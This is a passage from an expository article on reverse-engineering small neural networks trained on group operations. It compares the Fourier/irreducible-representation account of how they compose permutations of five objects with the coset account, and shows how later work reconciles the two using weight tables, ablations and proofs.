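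Within that class, the clock and pizza algorithms have the same circles in their embeddings, so the Fourier transform of the embedding does not distinguish them. Whether they count as different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a more abstract description.

Fourier features also appear in networks that learn operations other than addition, if the transform suits the operation. Gromov's networks learned modular multiplication, but he found no formula for their weights. In the ordinary Fourier basis, a network that multiplies modulo 113 seems to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this comes from analysing multiplication with a transform designed for addition. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying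 two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so their product is $3^5 = 5$. Once the inputs are listed by exponent, the Fourier transform of the transformer's embedding is again sparse, and the neurons again cluster by frequency. The non-zero numbers modulo 113 form a cyclic group of order 112 under multiplication, and the weights contain the waves of that group. Chughtai and colleagues similarly recovered the addition circuit by treating addition as composition in $C_{113}$. Their formulation also applies to groups whose elements cannot all be listed as powers of a single element.

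## Irreducible representations as the general form of the Fourier account

Chughtai and colleagues call this formulation group composition via representations, or GCR. It replaces the sines and cosines used for modular addition with the matrices of an irrep. For a finite group $G$ and an irrep $\rho$ of dimension $d$, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
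2. Multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the score $\mathrm{tr}\big[\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big] = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$.

The third step looks like another matrix multiplication, but it is much easier than the second. Every candidate has its own fixed output weights, and those weights can hold the entries of $\rho(c^{-1})$. The score is then a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(ab)$:

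$$\mathrm{tr}\big[\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})\big] = \sum_{i,j}\rho(ab)_{ij}\,\rho(c^{-1})_{ji}.$$

As in modular addition, only the second step needs the ReLU.

### When the right answer wins

Let $t = abc^{-1}$. By the earlier eigenvalue argument, $\chi_\rho(t)$ reaches its maximum, $d$, exactly when $\rho(t) = I$. The correct answer, $c = ab$, gives $t = e$, so it always gets the highest possible score.

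A wrong answer can tie with the correct answer $ab$ if $\rho$ sends an element other than the identity to $I$. The elements that $\rho$ sends to $I$ form a normal subgroup called the kernel, and the candidates with the top score are exactly the coset of the kernel that contains $ab$. The peak is therefore unique when the kernel contains only the identity, that is, when $\rho$ is faithful. In $S_5$ every irrep of dimension above 1 is faithful. The kernel of the sign irrep consists of the 60 even permutations, so 60 candidates share the top score.

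A network can also add the characters of several irreps, each with a positive coefficient. Every term peaks at $c = ab$, so the sum does too, and a wrong answer ties with the correct one only if its $t$ lies in the kernel of every irrep. Two irreps can therefore single out the correct answer together even if neither does alone. In $C_6$, frequency 2 doesn't distinguish $t = 0$ from $t = 3$, and frequency 3 doesn't distinguish 0, 2 and 4. Their sum, $\cos(2\pi t/3) + \cos(\pi t)$, is 2 at $t = 0$ and at most 0.5 elsewhere.

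### Modular addition, line by line

For $C_{113}$ and frequency $k$, let $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ and let $R(x)$ be the rotation by the angle $\omega x$. The first step of GCR looks up $R(a)$ and $R(b)$. Each of these matrices contains only a cosine and a sine, so the lookup gives $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$, the same four numbers that Nanda and colleagues found in the embedding. The second step multiplies the matrices:

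$$R(a)R(b) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b & -\sin\omega a\cos\omega b - \cos\omega a\sin\omega b \\ \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b & \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b \end{pmatrix}.$$

These entries are the angle-addition formulas for $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$, so the trigonometric identities in the modular-addition circuit are the rule for multiplying rotation matrices, written out entry by entry. In the third step, the inverse of $c$ is $-c$, and the trace of $R(a+b)R(-c)$ is $2\cos\omega(a+b-c)$. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ absorbs the factor of 2, and summing over the key frequencies gives the earlier formula for the logits. Because 113 is prime, the group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so every non-trivial irrep is faithful and every frequency can identify the answer.

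So far this only restates the Fourier account in terms of irreps, but researchers can use the restatement to work out what to look for in networks trained on groups that have no frequencies. A network that runs GCR should have lookup tables built from the matrix entries of one or more irreps. For $S_5$, the trivial and sign irreps cannot identify the answer even together, so the network must use at least one irrep of dimension 4 or more.

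### A network that composes permutations

Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered one $S_5$ network, which has 128 hidden neurons and no biases. They first examined only its outputs, which are 120 logits for each of 14,400 input pairs. For each irrep, they computed the logit similarity, which is the cosine similarity between the logits and the characters $\chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$ across all input pairs. It is 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other non-trivial irreps. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared similarities add, and the standard and sign characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only the two-character approximation lowers the loss by 70%.

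That fit is unusually good for $S_5$. In three other networks with the same architecture and different seeds, characters explain only 39% to 60% of the logit variance. The weights give a cleaner result:

| Share of variance | Sign | Standard | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left input table | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Right input table | 6.95% | 93.0% | 0.00% |
| Output weights | 9.58% | 84.5% | 5.96% |
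| Random weights, on average | 0.8% | 13.3% | 85.8% |

Each input table assigns a vector to each of 120 permutations, so its rank could be as high as 120, but it is 17. Sixteen directions correspond to the entries of the standard irrep and one to the sign.

The hidden neurons divide in the same way. In the network, 119 neurons carry only the standard irrep, seven carry only the sign, and two never fire. The sign neurons are simple enough to work out completely. Write $s_a$ and $s_b$ for the signs of the inputs. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[s_a + s_b]$ outputs 2 if both permutations are even and 0 otherwise, so

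$$\mathrm{ReLU}[s_a+s_b] = \tfrac12\big(1 + s_a + s_b + s_as_b\big).$$

Apart from the constant, its variance comes in equal thirds from $a$, from $b$ and from the product, and the measured shares are 33.3% each. Combining the four possible choices of sign isolates the product:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}[s_a+s_b] + \mathrm{ReLU}[-s_a-s_b] - \mathrm{ReLU}[s_a-s_b] - \mathrm{ReLU}[-s_a+s_b] = 2s_as_b.$$

The paper prints plus signs throughout, which would give a constant, but the output weights it reports have the signs shown here. The network has two neurons of each of three kinds and only one of the fourth, which seems to be used in both copies of the formula. The two-neuron sign circuit described earlier needs an output bias, and this network has none.

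The standard neurons are harder to interpret because their inputs mix 16 matrix entries. Chughtai and colleagues projected the hidden activations onto the span of the entries of $\rho(ab)$ and then changed basis to recover the matrices, with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This small error is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the projection, a change of basis can recover the matrices exactly from any 16 independent combinations of the entries. The result does show that all 16 combinations are present, and the same procedure fails for irreps that the network hasn't learned.

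The output weights provide a more demanding check. The map from standard neurons to logits becomes a 16×16 matrix when written in bases matched to $\rho(ab)$ on one side and $\rho(c^{-1})$ on the other. This matrix is sparse, and its large entries are nearly equal and link entry $ij$ of $\rho(ab)$ to entry $ji$ of $\rho(c^{-1})$, as in the trace formula in step 3.

The network also depends on these components, as the following interventions show. Guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79.

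| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Remove the standard $\rho(ab)$ directions from the hidden activations | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign $\rho(ab)$ direction from the hidden activations | 0.0009 |
| Replace the hidden activations with the entries of $\rho(ab)$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the 17 directions in the output weights | $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
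| Keep only the rest of the output weights | 4.80 |

Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ from the activations doesn't change the loss. GCR predicts this, because its last step uses only $\rho(ab)$.

### What the sign irrep contributes

Removing the sign direction multiplies the loss by almost 400, though the loss stays far below chance. The calculation below, which uses the characters of $S_5$ rather than measurements, suggests why the sign irrep helps so much even though it isn't enough to determine the answer.

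As for $S_3$, the standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it fixes, minus one. A problem sheet from UC Davis asks students to prove that this function is an irreducible character of $S_n$. Durham University's *Character theory* lists its values for each type of permutation, along with the sign and the number of permutations of that type. For fixed inputs $a$ and $b$, $abc^{-1}$ takes each value in the group once as $c$ varies, so the number of permutations of a given type is also the number of candidates $c$ for which $abc^{-1}$ has that type.

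| Type of $abc^{-1}$ | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard + ½ sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (right answer) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3-cycle | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3-cycle and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 4-cycle | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5-cycle | 24 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

With the standard irrep alone, the right answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, the ten that differ from it by a swap, score 2, so the margin is 2. Swaps are odd, so adding half the sign character raises the right answer's score by 0.5 and lowers these ten scores by 0.5, which makes the margin 3. Adding more of the sign character doesn't widen the margin further, because 3-cycles are even, so the answers that differ from the right one by a 3-cycle rise with it and stay 3 below.

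The trained network is close to this optimum. All irreducible characters of $S_5$ have the same mean square, so the ratio of the two coefficients equals the ratio of the two logit similarities, $0.509/0.767 \approx 0.66$, a little more than one half. If the logits consisted of exactly these two characters, a loss of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ would require a coefficient of about 5.7 on the standard character, compared with about 8.2 without the sign character. The seven sign neurons may therefore allow much smaller weights in the other 119, which weight decay favours.

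This could explain why a network keeps the sign irrep, but probably not why the network learns it at all. The sign irrep appears in the logits around step 250, and the standard irrep only around step 50,000. Chughtai and colleagues also saw smaller networks learn the sign early and then never generalise. The margin also doesn't predict which four-dimensional irrep a network will learn. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign gives another irrep whose character has a margin of 3 on its own, yet networks learn it less often than the standard one.

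### Whether finding irreps is evidence at all

Every function on a group is a linear combination of the matrix entries of the group's irreps, so projecting a network's weights onto all the irreps will account for 100% of the weights, even if they are random. On this view, finding irreps in a trained network is a result of the analyst's choice of coordinates and is not evidence about the network.

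The premise is correct, but the evidence for GCR is that so few irreps account for most of the variance in the weights. The 17 directions of the standard and sign irreps would hold about 14% of the variance in random weights, but they hold nearly all of the variance in the two input tables and 94% in the output weights. The choice of coordinates doesn't guarantee that these three sets of weights use the same two irreps, or that each active neuron uses only one of them.

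The logits need a separate baseline, because correct answers alone produce some correlation with characters. Suppose a network gave every right answer the same high logit and every wrong answer the same low one. Its logits would be the indicator function of the identity, evaluated at $abc^{-1}$, plus a constant. That function is a sum of all the characters weighted by dimension, so an irrep of dimension $d$ would explain $d^2/119$ of the variance. The standard and sign irreps together would explain $17/119$, or 14.3%. In the network they explain 84.8%, so accuracy alone doesn't account for the fit. Among the other three $S_5$ networks, the lowest share explained was 39%. That network used four of the six non-trivial irreps, which would explain $58/119$, or 49%, in the baseline case. Its share of variance explained is therefore no evidence for GCR, and any evidence has to come from the weights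 and the interventions.

The interventions provide another answer to the objection. Deleting 16 particular directions makes the network fail, and deleting the others improves it. A choice of coordinates can't explain the failure, much less the improvement. But deletion only shows which functions the network needs, not how it computes them. For example, the three-step function on $S_3$ described earlier is also a combination of matrix entries of the standard representation, but it can be explained without matrices.

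### The unexplained multiplication

The abstract of a workshop version, *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, describes the algorithm as "converting group composition to matrix multiplication". For the sign irrep, the multiplication is fully visible, but it involves only two numbers, each either 1 or −1. Wu and colleagues object that in higher dimensions the account treats the ReLU computation as a black box.

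Chughtai and colleagues do offer a suggestion. If $x$ and $y$ take only the values −1, 0 and 1, as most entries of their matrices do, then

$$xy = \mathrm{ReLU}[x+y-1] + \mathrm{ReLU}[-x-y-1] - \mathrm{ReLU}[x-y-1] - \mathrm{ReLU}[-x+y-1].$$

The formula is correct, but the network has too few neurons to apply it entry by entry. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 products of numbers, which would need 256 neurons, and the network has 119. The paper says that the network probably uses a more efficient method, and it mentions Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. Applied twice, Strassen's algorithm reduces the 64 products to 49, which would still need 196 neurons. The formula also needs a constant inside each ReLU, but the hidden layer has no bias to provide one.

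The entries of $\rho(a)$, $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(ab)$ leave 12% of the variance in the standard neurons' activations unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues regard this residue as a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, and they found that removing it doesn't affect performance. Modular addition can be used to test whether a by-product of this size is plausible. For an ideal neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos x + \cos y]$, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for the two inputs, including their phases, the variance can be calculated exactly and divided into explained and unexplained parts in the same way.

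| Part of the activation | Standard neurons in $S_5$, measured | Ideal cyclic neuron, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| First input alone | 39.6% | 37.2% |
| Second input alone | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| Product (for the cyclic group, the sum $a+b$) | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| Everything else | 12.1% | 14.7% |

The agreement supports the by-product explanation, but it is only suggestive because the groups differ. In the cyclic case, 10.9 of the 14.7 points come from the wave in $a-b$, which is exactly as large as the useful wave in $a+b$. The unused parts can also reach the output. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that characters explain only part of the logits because the directions for $\rho(ab)$ aren't orthogonal to the rest of the activations, so the output weights pick up unwanted terms.

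The same comparison also weakens the case for matrix multiplication. The ideal neuron only adds two numbers and sets negative sums to zero, yet its output includes a term in their product, among other terms. An explanation still has to show how the outputs of 119 such neurons add up so that the useful terms reinforce one another and the others cancel. For modular addition, the arrangement of the neurons' phases explains this.

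GCR has no counterpart to these phases for $S_5$. A standard neuron's lookup function for the first input has the form $\mathrm{tr}[\rho(a)A]$, where $A$ is a 4×4 matrix of coefficients. The lookup function for the second input and the output weights each have their own matrix, so a neuron has 48 coefficients in total, and GCR does not restrict them for an individual neuron. Wu and colleagues studied these coefficients and arrived at a more complete description. Stander and colleagues, who repeated the experiment and did not find matrix multiplication beyond the sign irrep, noticed that the lookup functions take only a few distinct values.

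## Cosets as a rival account

Stander and colleagues first recast the permutation results in terms of the group Fourier transform and saw the same concentration on a few irreps. They then plotted the values of one neuron's lookup function on the 120 permutations in $S_5$. The values fell into six narrow clusters, one for each coset of a subgroup of order 20. Almost all the other neurons had a similar structure. The researchers concluded that the networks multiply permutations by testing which cosets the product lies in.

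### The sign neuron

The simplest neuron tracks parity. It looks up the sign of the left input and the negated sign of the right input, which gives four cases.

| Left input | Right input | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

(The paper's text swaps the last two cases, but Stander and colleagues' diagram of the neuron agrees with this table.)

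When the neuron fires, the product is always odd. When it doesn't fire, the product is even in only two cases out of three, because the ReLU maps both 0 and −2 to 0. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires only in the odd case that the first one misses, which completes the two-neuron sign circuit described earlier. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

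### Testing one coset of the product

Parity works because the even permutations form a normal subgroup, and $S_5$ has no other proper nontrivial one. Stander and colleagues found that the networks compute the rest of the answer using a weaker property, which holds for any subgroup $H$ and any conjugate $K$ of $H$. Some coset $S$ is both a right coset of $H$ and a left coset of $K$, and each right coset of $H$ can be paired with one left coset of $K$ so that, for any $a$ in the right coset, $ab$ lies in $S$ exactly when $b$ lies in the paired left coset.

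Their example uses $H_1$ and $H_5$, the subgroups of $S_5$ that leave 1 and 5 in place. The right cosets of $H_1$ group permutations by which number they send to 1, and the left cosets of $H_5$ group them by where they send 5. The neuron looks up these values:

| $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value if $a$ sends $p$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value if $b$ sends 5 to $p$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

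The product $ab$ applies $b$ first. Suppose $b$ sends 5 to $q$, and $a$ sends $p$ to 1. Then $ab$ sends 5 to 1 exactly when $p = q$. In that case both values come from the same column and cancel. Otherwise their sum is $2(q-p)$, which isn't zero. The shared coset is therefore the set of permutations that send 5 to 1. (The paper's worked products use the opposite order, so there the coset consists of permutations that send 1 to 5.)

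Of the 25 combinations of $p$ and $q$, five give a sum of zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. The neuron fires only when the sum is positive, and in those cases the product never sends 5 to 1. When the neuron doesn't fire, the product sends 5 to 1 in a third of the cases. As with parity, a second neuron with both signs reversed resolves the ambiguity, because the two outputs add up to $2|q-p|$, which is zero exactly when the product lies in the shared coset.

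### How 25 tests identify a permutation

$S_5$ has 25 pairs $(H_i, H_j)$, and each tests whether the product sends $j$ to $i$. The 25 results are the entries of the product's 5×5 permutation matrix, so they determine the product. Stander and colleagues found that the output layers use these neurons to identify the product in almost exactly this way.

A short calculation shows that one neuron per pair is enough, even though each neuron alone is ambiguous. Give every pair the values in the table above, and let the neuron for "$j$ to $i$" subtract its activation from the logit of every candidate $c$ that sends $j$ to $i$. The logit of $c$ is then

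$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[2(q_j-p_j)\big], \qquad q_j = b(j), \quad p_j = a^{-1}(c(j)).$$

For the right answer, $p_j = q_j$ for every $j$, so the logit is 0. For any other candidate, at least one difference is non-zero. Both lists contain each of the numbers 1 to 5 once, so the differences add up to zero and at least one must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore scores −2 or less. This network multiplies permutations of five objects with 25 hidden neurons, whereas the trained networks have 128. But it needs all 25 neurons to use the same five values, which the coset account doesn't require.

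According to Stander and colleagues, the same construction works for every subgroup of $S_n$ except the alternating group, although other subgroups may need more neurons.

### How common the pattern is

To measure the pattern, they define the coset concentration of a function $f$ with respect to a subgroup $H$ as

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH}\mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]},$$

where $f|_{gH}$ is $f$ restricted to one coset. (For functions on the other side, right cosets replace left ones.) The value is 0 if $f$ is constant on every coset. If $H$ is the whole group there is only one coset and the value is 1, so a neuron scores below 1 only if some smaller subgroup describes it better than no grouping at all. The subgroup containing only the identity doesn't count, because every function is constant on single elements.

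The numerator sums over cosets instead of averaging, so 1 is a strict threshold. $H_1$ has five cosets, so a function scores below 1 on it only if the cosets account for more than 80% of its variance. For random weights on $S_5$ and a subgroup with $m$ cosets, the expected value is about $m(120-m)/119$, which is at least 1.98 for the subgroups that count.

The neuron with six clusters shows how the pattern forms. Its subgroup has the same structure as the maps $x \mapsto ux+v$ modulo 5 with $u \neq 0$. After 100,000 training steps, $C_H$ was 2.96 and the neuron's overall variance was 5.23, so the six cosets accounted for about half of the variance. After 130,000 steps, $C_H$ was below $10^{-5}$, even though the overall variance had risen to 9.06. In a typical network, the median concentration drops abruptly from about 1 to nearly 0 as the validation loss becomes small.

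Stander and colleagues computed this measure for every pairing of a neuron with a subgroup. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and $S_6$ has 1,455. Across 128 networks for $S_5$ and 100 for $S_6$, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 on their best subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below $10^{-6}$. Subgroups that leave one object in place appear in every network. Many networks use several kinds of subgroup, often including some that only one or two neurons use.

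They then removed the neurons that scored 1 or more. The accuracy of 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks didn't change, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. Fewer than 1% of neurons scored that high, about one per network, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Stricter thresholds are more informative. At $10^{-5}$, the median network loses 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the networks keep 100% accuracy. At $10^{-7}$, the accuracy of many networks collapses, but the median network loses 42 neurons and still has 100% accuracy. The networks therefore depend mainly on their most sharply concentrated neurons.

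### Breaking the circuit on purpose

Stander and colleagues also tested predictions of the coset account by altering the computation. The results are averages over the 128 $S_5$ networks. $\mathcal N(\mu, \cdot)$ is normally distributed noise with mean $\mu$, added to the sums before the ReLU.

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
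| Flip the sign of both inputs' values | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Flip the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Flip the right sign only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(0, 0.1)$ | 99.99% | $2.96 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(0, 1)$ | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(1, 1)$ | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise from $\mathcal N(-1, 1)$ | 98% | 0.0021 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ |

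Swapping the left and right embeddings reduces the network to guessing, as expected, because the left embedding stores right cosets and the right embedding stores left cosets. Flipping the signs of both embeddings leaves every zero sum at zero. In the 25-neuron network above, it changes no logits, because the positive and negative differences have the same total. Flipping only one sign moves the zeros to the wrong pairs of cosets. The 25-neuron network would then always give its top score to a wrong permutation, which fits an accuracy of 0% and a loss far worse than chance. Noise with a positive mean does more damage than noise with a negative mean because it makes neurons fire when their output should be zero, whereas the ReLU keeps that output at zero after a negative shift.

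The 25-neuron network also accounts for the last row, even though the networks never trained with absolute values. An absolute value counts the negative differences as well as the positive ones, so every logit doubles. Wu and colleagues give essentially the same explanation for trained networks. Doubling also predicts roughly the size of the effect. If about ten wrong answers share most of the loss, doubling the logits turns a loss of $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ into its square divided by ten, or $3.9 \times 10^{-13}$. The agreement is only approximate evidence, since the table shows averages over many networks.

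All these results fit the coset account, but they don't rule out other accounts, because Wu and colleagues saw changes in the same directions in networks trained on a group that has no cosets to use.

### The case against matrix multiplication

GCR requires the network to store the matrices of an irrep and multiply them. Stander and colleagues looked for both and found neither, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They accept that the weights concentrate on particular irreps but attribute this to the cosets. They prove that a function constant on the cosets of $H$ contains only the irreps that appear when $G$ permutes those cosets. When $S_5$ permutes the five cosets of $H_1$, for example, only the trivial and standard irreps appear.

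Cosets also explain why the logits correlate with characters. Suppose a network scores each candidate $c$ by counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both $c$ and $ab$. This count is the number of objects that $c$ and $ab$ send to the same place, which equals the number that $abc^{-1}$ leaves fixed. That number is the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ plus one, so a network that only counts shared cosets can produce exactly the logits that GCR predicts. The 25-neuron network weights its tests unequally, but the standard character still explains 53% of the variance in its logits. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered, it explains about 59% (the square of the network's logit similarity, 0.767).

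The same reasoning applies to the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered from the hidden activations. The 25 coset memberships of $ab$ are the entries of its permutation matrix, and a change of basis turns them into the entries of $\rho(ab)$ for the standard irrep, plus a constant. So $\rho(ab)$ should be recoverable under either account. The accounts differ on whether the network computes it by multiplying matrices or by comparing two looked-up numbers, and only the coset account describes how ReLU neurons could do the computation.

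Stander and colleagues add that irreps and subgroups don't correspond one to one. $S_5$ has 7 irreps and 156 subgroups, and $S_{12}$ has 77 irreps and more than 10 billion subgroups. This proves that the two accounts aren't equivalent, but not which is right. The raw count also exaggerates the difference, because conjugate subgroups involve the same irreps, and the 156 subgroups form only 19 conjugacy classes. Better evidence comes from some neurons that concentrate on the cosets of a subgroup of order 10, isomorphic to the symmetry group of a regular pentagon. Their weights lie in one of the two five-dimensional irreps of $S_5$, and which one varies between runs. Under GCR, these would be two different circuits, but Stander and colleagues find that they behave identically.

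They also compared output weights. The mean correlation is 0.814 between neurons that test the same coset and −0.002 between neurons whose subgroups are merely conjugate. The high correlation supports the coset account. The near-zero correlation is less of a problem for GCR than they suggest, because different matrix entries of one irrep are orthogonal functions, so neurons that share an irrep needn't have correlated outputs. The improvement with absolute values doesn't count against GCR, because GCR doesn't specify how the ReLU multiplies and so makes no prediction about that improvement.

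### Where the predictions differ

The coset account predicts that a neuron that tests a coset of $H_1$ can look up only five values. GCR allows a standard neuron to look up a different value for each of the 120 permutations, because it doesn't restrict the coefficients of the neuron's lookup function. The coset account also predicts that the left and right tables use conjugate subgroups and that their values cancel on the shared coset. The trained networks have all three properties.

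GCR, on the other hand, has a separate circuit for each irrep, which fits the finding that each neuron ends up with a single irrep. The coset account doesn't predict this in general. Besides the whole group and the trivial subgroup, $S_5$ has 17 conjugacy classes of subgroups, and the indicator function of the subgroup, minus its average, lies in a single irrep for only three of them. For the subgroup of permutations that preserve a division of the five objects into a pair and a triple, the same function is 44.4% standard and 55.6% five-dimensional. (The shares are proportional to the dimensions, 4 and 5; the paper's table swaps them.) Trained neurons nevertheless assign values to the cosets so that all but one irrep cancel. Stander and colleagues say they can't explain this, but suggest it may come from training that maximises the margin.

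The accounts differ most for addition modulo a prime, which GCR covers without any change. Since 113 is prime, the only subgroups of $C_{113}$ are the identity alone and the whole group. The cosets of the first are single numbers, and the second has only one coset, so neither can split the problem into smaller tests. Exact cosets therefore can't explain how a network adds modulo 113, although later work proposes approximate ones.

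## Reconciling representations and cosets

Wu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts. GCR doesn't specify which combination of an irrep's matrix entries each neuron uses, so they trained the same kind of network and examined these combinations. They found that the combinations come from small sets of vectors that the irrep permutes, and that cosets appear as a by-product.

### Vectors that an irrep permutes

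The standard irrep $\rho$ of $S_5$ acts on vectors with five coordinates that sum to zero, by shuffling the coordinates. Take the five basis vectors of ordinary five-dimensional space and subtract 0.2 from every coordinate. The first becomes

$$v_1 = (0.8,\,-0.2,\,-0.2,\,-0.2,\,-0.2),$$

and $v_2$ to $v_5$ have their 0.8 in the other positions. A permutation $\sigma$ sends $v_i$ to $v_{\sigma(i)}$, so the irrep only ever exchanges these five vectors. They add up to zero, and any two of them form the same angle, about 104.5 degrees. The same construction for $S_3$ gives three vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

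Wu and colleagues define a $\rho$-set as a finite set of vectors that $\rho$ permutes. They extracted such sets directly from trained weights, finding a tetrahedron for $S_4$ and an icosahedron for the alternating group $A_5$.

Every vector belongs to some $\rho$-set, because applying all the matrices $\rho(g)$ to it produces at most $|G|$ vectors. For a typical vector under the standard irrep of $S_5$, this set has 120 members. The set above has only five because the 24 permutations that fix object $i$ also fix $v_i$. The elements that fix a vector form a subgroup, called the vector's stabiliser, and two elements send the vector to the same place exactly when they lie in the same left coset of that subgroup.

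### From single neurons to a circuit

In GCR, a neuron that uses a $d$-dimensional irrep has three coefficient matrices:

$$l(x) = \mathrm{tr}[\rho(x)A], \qquad r(y) = \mathrm{tr}[\rho(y)B], \qquad u(z) = \mathrm{tr}[\rho(z)C].$$

For the standard irrep of $S_5$ they hold 48 numbers. Wu and colleagues recovered the matrices by regression and found that $C$ is close to a positive multiple of $BA$. They had guessed this relation from modular addition, where the output phase depends on the input phases in a similar way. Each matrix also has rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. After grouping the resulting vectors into clusters, they arrived at these formulas, up to scale:

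$$l(x) = v^\top\rho(x)a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)w, \qquad u(z) = -v^\top\rho(z)w.$$

Here $v$ and $w$ belong to one $\rho$-set $\mathcal B$, and all neurons in the circuit share the vector $a$. Every pair $(v, w)$ has its own neuron, or several neurons whose combined weight is the same for every pair. So the 48 numbers reduce to a choice of pair and a scale, plus one vector that the whole circuit has in common. The circuit's contribution to the logit is

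$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{v,w\in\mathcal B} v^\top\rho(z)w\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^\top\rho(x)a - a^\top\rho(y)w\big].$$

As written, each term depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. The sum does not, and a change of variables brings this out. Set $v = \rho(x)v'$ and $w = \rho(y^{-1})w'$. Since $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y^{-1})$ only permute $\mathcal B$, the new vectors $v'$ and $w'$ run over the same set as the old ones. The matrices preserve length, so the transpose of $\rho(x)$ is $\rho(x^{-1})$, and the sum becomes

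$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{v',w'\in\mathcal B} v'^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})w'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(v'-w')\big].$$

The inputs no longer appear inside the ReLU, and the remaining expression depends only on $t = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Because of it, the circuit's ranking of right and wrong answers for one pair of inputs determines its ranking for all 14,400 pairs.

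### Why the right answer wins for permutations

Let $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$, with $k$-th coordinate $a_k$. The circuit's neuron for the pair $(v_i, v_j)$ then looks up $a_p$ if $x$ sends $p$ to $i$, and $-a_q$ if $y$ sends $j$ to $q$. Its output weight is −0.8 for candidates that send $j$ to $i$ and 0.2 for all others. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the circuit is the 25-neuron network built earlier to show that coset tests can identify a permutation, so each neuron both tests a coset and uses an irrep.

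For the five vectors, the general formula simplifies to

$$f(z \mid x,y) = \text{constant} - \sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a_{t(k)} - a_k\big].$$

The right answer therefore gets the strictly highest logit for the same reason as before, as long as the coordinates of $a$ are all distinct. The margin is the smallest gap between any two coordinates of $a$, which is 2 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest logit for any $a$, though it ties with a wrong answer if two coordinates are equal. They prove this only for irreps that, together with trivial ones, make up the whole permutation action on the $\rho$-set.

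The formula also helps explain why characters only partly fit the logits. Suppose two candidates differ from the right answer by a swap, so that $t$ is (12) for one and (15) for the other. The formula lowers the first candidate's logit by 2 and the second's by 8, but every character gives both the same score because all swaps are conjugate. A network can therefore solve the task perfectly with one irrep and still have logits that no sum of characters reproduces.

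### Modular addition as the continuous case

Modular addition fits the same neuron formula if the whole unit circle takes the place of the finite set. Let $\rho(x)$ be the rotation by $\omega x$, let $a$ point in the direction of angle 0, and place $v$ at angle $-\varphi$ and $w$ at angle $\psi + 180°$. The three functions become

$$l(x) = \cos(\omega x+\varphi), \qquad r(y) = \cos(\omega y+\psi), \qquad u(z) = \cos(\omega z+\varphi+\psi).$$

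These are the weights that Gromov wrote down, in which the output phase is the sum of the input phases. So the vectors $v$ and $w$ provide what GCR lacked for $S_5$, a counterpart of phases.

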